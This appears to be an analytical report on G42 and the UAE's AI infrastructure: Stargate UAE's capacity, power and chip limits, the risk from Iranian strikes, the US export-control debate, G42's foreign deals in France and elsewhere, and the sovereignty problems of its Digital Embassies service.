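The five-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus would cover ten square miles (26 square kilometres) of Abu Dhabi. G42 builds it, and American companies help operate it. The agreement reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, who could serve nearly half the world's population from there with little network delay, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE therefore gets a large hosting business and a place in American companies' networks, but it does not get five gigawatts of its own to use as it likes.

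Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt, at a cost of $30 billion. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) sets out who does what:

- G42 builds the cluster, through Khazna.
- OpenAI and Oracle operate it.
- Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, a version of Blackwell.
- Cisco supplies networking and security.
- SoftBank is a partner, but the announcement gives it no specific task.

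The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, but there is no good public evidence that this capacity is running. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional article from UAE Preferred, gives an earlier target of the third quarter. Reuters still described the 200 megawatts as due in September. A press release of 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year". No partner appears to have announced a start since.

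The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres from satellite images. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists no operating capacity and two partly built buildings, but the latest image is from November 2025, so it cannot show whether any capacity has opened since. Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operating around 1 December 2026. The UAE Embassy gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, but no other account of the project supports that, and 200 megawatts is the safer estimate. Chips have arrived and construction is well under way, so a start around the end of the year is plausible.

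### How much power the chips need

The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its November 2025 licence would not use even 200 megawatts of power. Nvidia sells GB300 chips in cabinets of 72, and each cabinet draws about 140 kilowatts, according to an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce, cited by IT Business Net. That is 1.94 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cabinet's other equipment, or about 68 megawatts for 35,000 chips. Cooling and other building needs add around 18% in a modern Emirati data centre, bringing the total to about 80 megawatts.

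The licence therefore covers about a third of the first phase if the 200 megawatts refer to computing equipment alone, or 40% if they include cooling. Filling the phase with computing equipment would take about 103,000 chips. Peng Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would bring all 200 megawatts online, but this would have needed further chips, perhaps through Oracle's licences. Since July G42 has been able to buy more without a licence. (TNW wrote of 35,000 "systems", but 35,000 full cabinets would draw 4.9 gigawatts, nearly as much as the entire campus.)

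By the same arithmetic, the UAE's reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would draw about 970 megawatts if the chips were like these. If the UAE used its full allowance every year, filling the campus's five gigawatts would take around five years. G42's own 20% would add less than 200 megawatts a year.

Electricity is a harder constraint than the campus's publicity suggests. Running at full load all year, five gigawatts of computing equipment would consume 43.8 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the 173 terawatt-hours that the UAE used in 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same share. Cooling raises the total to 51.7 terawatt-hours, or 30%. No data centre runs at full load all year, but even at 70% the campus would need about 36 terawatt-hours including cooling, compared with the roughly 3 that all the UAE's data centres used in 2025.

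The plan is to power the campus with nuclear, solar and gas. At full load, including cooling, it would need slightly more than the capacity of Barakah, the country's only nuclear power station. Barakah already supplies homes and industry, and solar panels produce nothing at night, so much of the additional power would probably have to come from gas. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast in March 2026 that all UAE data centres together would use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030. Stargate UAE alone, at 70% load, would use 7.2 terawatt-hours a year, so Wood Mackenzie either left most of the project out of its forecast or expects it to be late.

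### The Iran war

The alliance also brought a military risk. The United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said the company lost both of its UAE data centres, which it ran through Amazon, on the first day of the war. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain cloud region or one of its zones in the UAE (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*).

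In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

Emirati officials have been rethinking the campus since the attacks began, according to six people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. For later phases, officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam them. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision, or how the redesign would affect costs and timing.

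G42 replied that work was going as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This does not really contradict the Reuters account, in which the first phase also goes ahead and only the later ones move.

Dispersal would suit answering users' requests, which many separate sites can handle. It is worse for training a very large model, which works best with all the chips close together. A project that began in Abu Dhabi would also need the political cooperation of other emirates, because the UAE's mountains are mostly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers.

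Al Olama made a similar argument at a Salesforce conference in September. He called data centres "more important than bridges" and told Benioff that the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop publicising their locations. Secrecy takes little effort and is worthwhile, but Iran has already published a map, and a site of ten square miles cannot be hidden from satellites.

### The American argument over the deal

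American supporters of the deal see it as a way to spread their country's technology before China spreads its own. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Gulf data centres aligned with American companies could outpace China's efforts in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, stressed the Gulf's capital, its energy, and its willingness to invest as much in the United States as at home. McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, but his point about energy is a good one, since American developers are struggling to find enough power.

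This is a strong argument for American data centres in the UAE, but a weaker one for letting G42 own the chips. The October 2025 licences brought American technology into the country only through American companies, and they would have produced most of the benefits Soliman describes.

Critics worry most about diversion, the leakage of chips or computing power to China. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) pointed to G42's alleged history of technology transfers to China and noted that the head of the export-control agency had admitted that enforcement was understaffed. Helberg answered that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. The United States also keeps an export-control officer in the UAE.

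Physical smuggling is probably a smaller danger than remote rental, because large cabinets of chips are hard to move unnoticed. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for chips going to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data-centre operators to look into who owns their customers. The bureau named five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore but not the UAE. G42's July approval probably does not exempt it from the new licence requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) classes as a control on end use. The rule closes the most obvious gap in the deal, if the understaffed bureau can enforce it.

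A second objection is that American AI companies could come to depend on computing power in another country, within range of Iranian missiles. Supporters reply that Emirati money is also building data centres in the United States, and that the later phases can be hardened. The war has made this objection much stronger than it was in 2025. But the UAE depends on the United States more than the United States depends on it. OpenAI and Oracle have other sites, while G42 has no comparable source of chips now that it has given up Huawei. Al Otaiba says "We are not hedging" and presents this as deliberate.

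The last dispute is over the US motives for approving the chip exports. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Democrats asked about World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of it shortly before Trump returned to office, and months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied a connection, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips and that the UAE could have obtained them anyway. No investigation has found wrongdoing. But his answer is incomplete, because in October 2025 the United States was willing to export chips to the UAE and still excluded G42.

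## What has G42 agreed with France and other countries?

The UAE's biggest AI project in Europe is a data-centre campus near Paris, backed by the Emirati company MGX rather than G42. G42 has two smaller deals in France and agreements in Italy, Greece, India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Kenya, most of which have not yet been carried out.

### Four French deals

The four French deals are easy to confuse because they all date from the first half of 2025 and several organisations are involved in more than one.

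France and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation in AI on 6 February 2025, during the visit to Paris described in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, signed for the UAE. The French presidency spoke of a campus of up to one gigawatt and investment of €30 billion to €50 billion, according to This is Beirut's *UAE to Invest Up to 50 Billion Euros in France* (2025). The French Foreign Ministry's *UAE* (2025) described a consortium of French and Emirati "champions", though headlines presented the investment as Emirati money. The framework seems to commit neither side to much. According to the law firm Akin's *UAE and French signed UAE-France Framework for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the two presidents stressed their intent to form partnerships and explore work on chips, data centres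 and training.

The campus now has a site at Fouju, a village about 40 kilometres from Paris. On 19 May 2025, MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia launched a joint venture to build it (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). The planned capacity has grown to 1.4 gigawatts, and the estimated cost is about €50 billion. This project carries out the February accord, so adding its cost to the sum in the accord would count the same campus twice.

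Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025), which the project company wrote for a public consultation, says that Campus IA, data-centre operators and AI companies would share the €50 billion cost, which includes servers and chips. Campus IA plans to fund its share through its four shareholders, later fundraising and bank loans. A member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, assumed instead in a question that MGX would provide the whole €50 billion. The first phase would cost about €8 billion, and MGX's share of that is unclear.

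RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, agreed to supply the Fouju campus with 240 megawatts by the end of 2027, with a second step of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The construction group Eiffage has a contract worth more than €120 million for the substation and shared infrastructure, according to Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026). Mistral has reserved up to 200 megawatts, which would take up most of the first grid connection.

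The project received its environmental permits on 29 July 2026 and its building permit on 28 August, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. It lists September as the start of work and early 2028 for the first three data centres. Full construction was unlikely to begin by September, because archaeologists are due to excavate 15 hectares until the end of the year and the timeline places the first-phase works in 2027 and 2028. Opponents had filed six legal challenges by late October, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. Such challenges do not automatically stop building in France, but they can make lenders wait.

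In June 2026 the partners announced a much larger plan, for up to three gigawatts across France. They had not yet chosen a second site, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). Al Mubarak, now secretary general of AIATC, witnessed the announcement with President Macron. He is also a director of G42, which is a founding partner of MGX but has no stated role of its own at Fouju.

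G42's own data-centre project is in Grenoble, in the French Alps. On 10 February 2025, four days after the governments' accord, AMD and G42 announced that Core42 would install AMD's AI chips there with a French company, DataOne (AMD, 2025). DCD's *G42 and DataOne to establish AI data center in France* reported that the companies did not disclose the investment or the capacity, and that they expected the facility to be fully operational by mid-2025.

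Core42 is a tenant of DataOne in Grenoble. DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, testified under oath to an Assemblée nationale hearing that his connectivity group, BSO, created the company in 2024 by buying two existing sites, at Eybens near Grenoble and Villefontaine near Lyon. Together the sites offered 15 megawatts for computing, and a debt fund and commercial banks helped finance them, according to Digitalisation World's *BSO unveils DataOne*. Beyney wants 200 megawatts at Eybens. In La Brèche's critical profile *Charles-Antoine Beyney* (2026), he complains that France needs three years for what takes a week in Dubai.

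It is doubtful whether Core42's machines in Grenoble are running. Two industry directories disagree about the site. DC Hub's *Core42 Grenoble France (DataOne)* lists the facility as under construction. Baxtel's *DataOne* lists the building as operational, but the building dates from 2008 and already had other customers, so it could be operational without Core42's machines. The directories are not strong evidence, but neither Core42 nor DataOne appears to have announced a start, more than a year after the target date.

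The last deal is G42's May 2025 partnership with Mistral, which G42 described as a plan to develop AI platforms and infrastructure together. Cabral (2025) reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 and France's Mistral AI team up for AI infrastructure* that it includes training models and building systems for particular industries. The partnership has no publicised budget, capacity or site, and it appears to have produced no joint product. Mistral has a much stronger connection to Abu Dhabi through its stake in Fouju and its 200 megawatts there.

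### London, Italy and Greece

G42 set up a London subsidiary, G42 Europe and UK, in June 2025. The subsidiary sells AI to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies, and seeks infrastructure deals with governments. According to Cabral's *Abu Dhabi's G42 sets up new unit to serve AI market*, its co-chairs are Omar Mir, a board member of the American technology consultancy World Wide Technology, and Martin Edelman, a G42 director and the company's general counsel.

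In February 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $40 billion across the whole Italian economy. That May, as part of the same strategy, G42 and the Italian start-up iGenius announced a large AI supercomputer. In October 2026, Core42 signed a smaller agreement, a memorandum of understanding with Assolombarda, the industry association of Lombardy, to share its expertise with more than 7,000 industrial companies, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and Assolombarda sign MoU on sovereign AI for Lombardy firms* (2026).

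Greece is the newest partner. G42 and five of its companies signed several memoranda in Athens on 22 October 2026, which Yovchev (2026), in *G42 in Greece*, set out one by one:

- Khazna and Core42 will explore an "AI factory", a data centre built for AI, with the Greek energy and infrastructure company Copelouzos.
- Inception42, another G42 company, will explore AI agents for the government, including tools to support cabinet meetings and track progress on official priorities.
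- Presight will explore software for public safety and city services, starting with waste collection and water networks.
- M42 will work with a life sciences park on genomics and medical research.

The partners gave no sums, capacity or opening date for the AI factory. *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026) also treats the agreements as initial. Presight's first demonstrations will use only synthetic and open data, which is sensible because Greece can judge the software before sharing any data about its citizens.

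### India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Kenya

In India, G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras are working with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government research organisation, to establish a national AI supercomputer. The machine would be located in India, which makes a large difference to who controls it. In Vietnam, G42 signed an agreement worth up to $1 billion with a local consortium to provide AI and cloud infrastructure across the country. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42* lists both projects among the 2026 announcements.

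In Kazakhstan, Presight has a more ordinary commercial deal, a contract to supply its technology to the capital, Astana. This is less impressive than a billion-dollar framework, but it gives Presight something to deliver and a paying customer.

The Kenyan project is the oldest. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package, built around a data centre at Olkaria that would run on geothermal power. They planned to open a Microsoft cloud region there within 24 months of signing final agreements, so the opening had no fixed date. The project does not appear to have passed its first stage.

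### How many have passed the first stage?

The table sorts the deals by the furthest stage each has clearly reached. The first stage includes memoranda, letters of intent, partnerships and framework agreements.

| Stage in late 2026 | Deal | Emirati party | What they announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | France-UAE framework | UAE government | One gigawatt, €30-50 billion, now taking shape at Fouju |
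| Memorandum | Mistral partnership | G42 | Joint AI platforms and infrastructure |
| Memorandum | Italian investment pledge | UAE government | $40 billion, across the economy |
| Memorandum | iGenius, Italy | G42 | An AI supercomputer |
| Memorandum | Assolombarda, Italy | Core42 | Sharing of expertise |
| Memorandum | Greece | G42 and five of its companies | An AI factory and software, with no sums |
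| Memorandum | India | G42 and MBZUAI | A national supercomputer |
| Memorandum | Vietnam | G42 | Up to $1 billion of AI and cloud infrastructure |
| Memorandum | Kenya | G42, with Microsoft | A geothermal data centre in a $1 billion package |
| Financed | Fouju, France | MGX | 1.4 gigawatts, about €50 billion; funds committed for early works only |
| Financed | Astana, Kazakhstan | Presight | A city technology contract |
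| Under construction | Grenoble, France | Core42 | AMD chips in DataOne's building |
| Operating | None confirmed | | |

Three of the twelve deals have passed the first stage. Without MGX's campus and the two deals between governments, nine deals by G42 and its companies remain, and two of them have passed that stage. The share would be even lower if each Greek memorandum were counted separately.

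The share is low partly because the Greek and Lombard memoranda are only weeks old and large data centres take years to build. But the Grenoble and Kenya projects have had plenty of time. The sums in the table are a poor guide to what G42 has done abroad, because the largest belong to MGX, the UAE government or projects without a firm date.

### Digital Embassies and Greenshield

In January 2026 G42 launched Digital Embassies and Greenshield, an offer for foreign governments to use computers already running elsewhere instead of waiting for a data centre at home. The Abu Dhabi Media Office said the offer promised immediate, remote AI with "full sovereign control". Digital Embassies seems to be the legal side and Greenshield the technical side. The 2025 French accord had already covered "Virtual Data Embassies", according to Middle East AI News' *France, UAE deal to build 1 Gigawatt AI data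 centre*.

Data normally falls under the law of the country where it is stored. A court or security agency there can order the operator to hand it over, whatever the law of the owner's country says. A data embassy needs an exception to this rule. Estonia got one through a 2017 treaty with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important state records in a data centre. The Luxembourg authorities may not enter Estonia's part of the building without permission. A country using G42's service would need a similar promise from the UAE's federal government, because a company cannot grant such an exception.

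Technical protection of the data depends on who holds the encryption keys. If G42 holds them, it can read the data, and so can anyone with power over G42. If the customer holds them, neither can read the stored files. Protecting data is harder with AI than it was with Estonia's backups, because a model cannot work on records that stay encrypted throughout. The usual solution is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the operator cannot inspect.

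Suppose a country of one million people wants an AI system to help its officials process tax and benefit claims, and needs about 500 advanced chips. At the 1.94 kilowatts per chip calculated earlier for Nvidia's GB300, this comes to roughly one megawatt, or 0.5% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. For the promise of full control to hold, the service would have to work roughly like this:

1. The country signs a treaty with the UAE, which agrees that the country's own law governs the data and that Emirati authorities will not seize or search it.
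2. Officials encrypt the records at home and keep the master key there.
3. Before releasing a working key, their system asks the chips in Abu Dhabi for cryptographic proof that they are running the approved software and nothing else.
4. The chips decrypt a claim inside their protected area, produce a recommendation, encrypt it and send it back.
5. An official at home reads the recommendation and decides the claim.

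If every step works, G42 never sees a readable tax record, but it can still switch the machines off. Encryption can't keep a service running, so a quarrel with Abu Dhabi, a cut undersea cable or an Iranian missile could stop the country's benefit system even if its data stayed secret. The damage to Amazon's data centres in the UAE in 2026 makes this a practical concern. The country would need a second copy of the data elsewhere, and enough computing power there to run a basic service.

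American monitoring is another difficulty, because the proposed common operating picture would presumably cover foreign governments' workloads too. It might show US officials who is using the machines, and how much, without revealing the contents. But US officials would still learn something about another government's work, which is hard to reconcile with "full sovereign control". It is also unclear how Emirati security agencies would behave in a crisis. The treaty would have to restrain the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs the company running the computers.

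### What each side gets

At Fouju, France mainly gains capital for a project that Mistral could not have paid for alone. The campus would have more capacity than all of France's existing data centres combined, according to Campus IA. The village, which has an annual budget of €650,000, expects millions of euros a year in tax. Jobs are a weaker argument for the project, as its backers expect 300 to 500, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. That is at least €100 million of investment per job, though Campus IA also forecasts more than 1,000 indirect jobs. A local environmental group calls the economic value questionable and objects to the 613 backup generators.

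MGX gets a share of a large European asset and closer ties with Nvidia and Mistral. G42 wants customers, and it probably also gained computing power in Grenoble that it could not easily install at home, because in February 2025 the United States restricted advanced chips going to the UAE far more tightly than those going to France.

Governments that sign with Abu Dhabi hope to get capacity and capital quickly. The capital is real, at least in France, but there is little evidence that projects get built quickly. Fouju will take nearly three years from launch to its first data centres, even with an accelerated grid connection, and Grenoble is late. Sheikh Tahnoon can speed up building in the UAE, but he has no authority over French planning inquiries. Digital Embassies could be much faster, but only because the customer gives up having the machines in its own country.

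Critics object that these deals replace dependence on American companies with dependence on both Abu Dhabi and American chips. An anonymous leaflet against the Fouju campus, *Projet Campus IA* (2026), mocks the idea that a project financed by the UAE serves French sovereignty. Campus IA answers that the computers will be in France and under French law, with Bpifrance as a shareholder to protect the national interest.

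Campus IA's argument is stronger. If relations with Abu Dhabi soured, France would still have the buildings, the power supply and whatever chips had arrived. Campus IA's dependence on Nvidia is more serious, but it would have the same problem if French investors had paid for everything. The Indian supercomputer should offer similar protection, provided that Indian staff can run it without outside help.

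The objection is much stronger against Digital Embassies. A government that rents from an American cloud company already has to worry about decisions in Washington. If it used G42's computers in Abu Dhabi, it would have to worry about decisions in both capitals. G42's current American approval to receive chips without a licence also runs only until April 2027. For a small country with no data centre of its own, the service could still be useful for translation, research or a public information chatbot. But it would be unwise to run tax or benefits systems on it without a working backup elsewhere.
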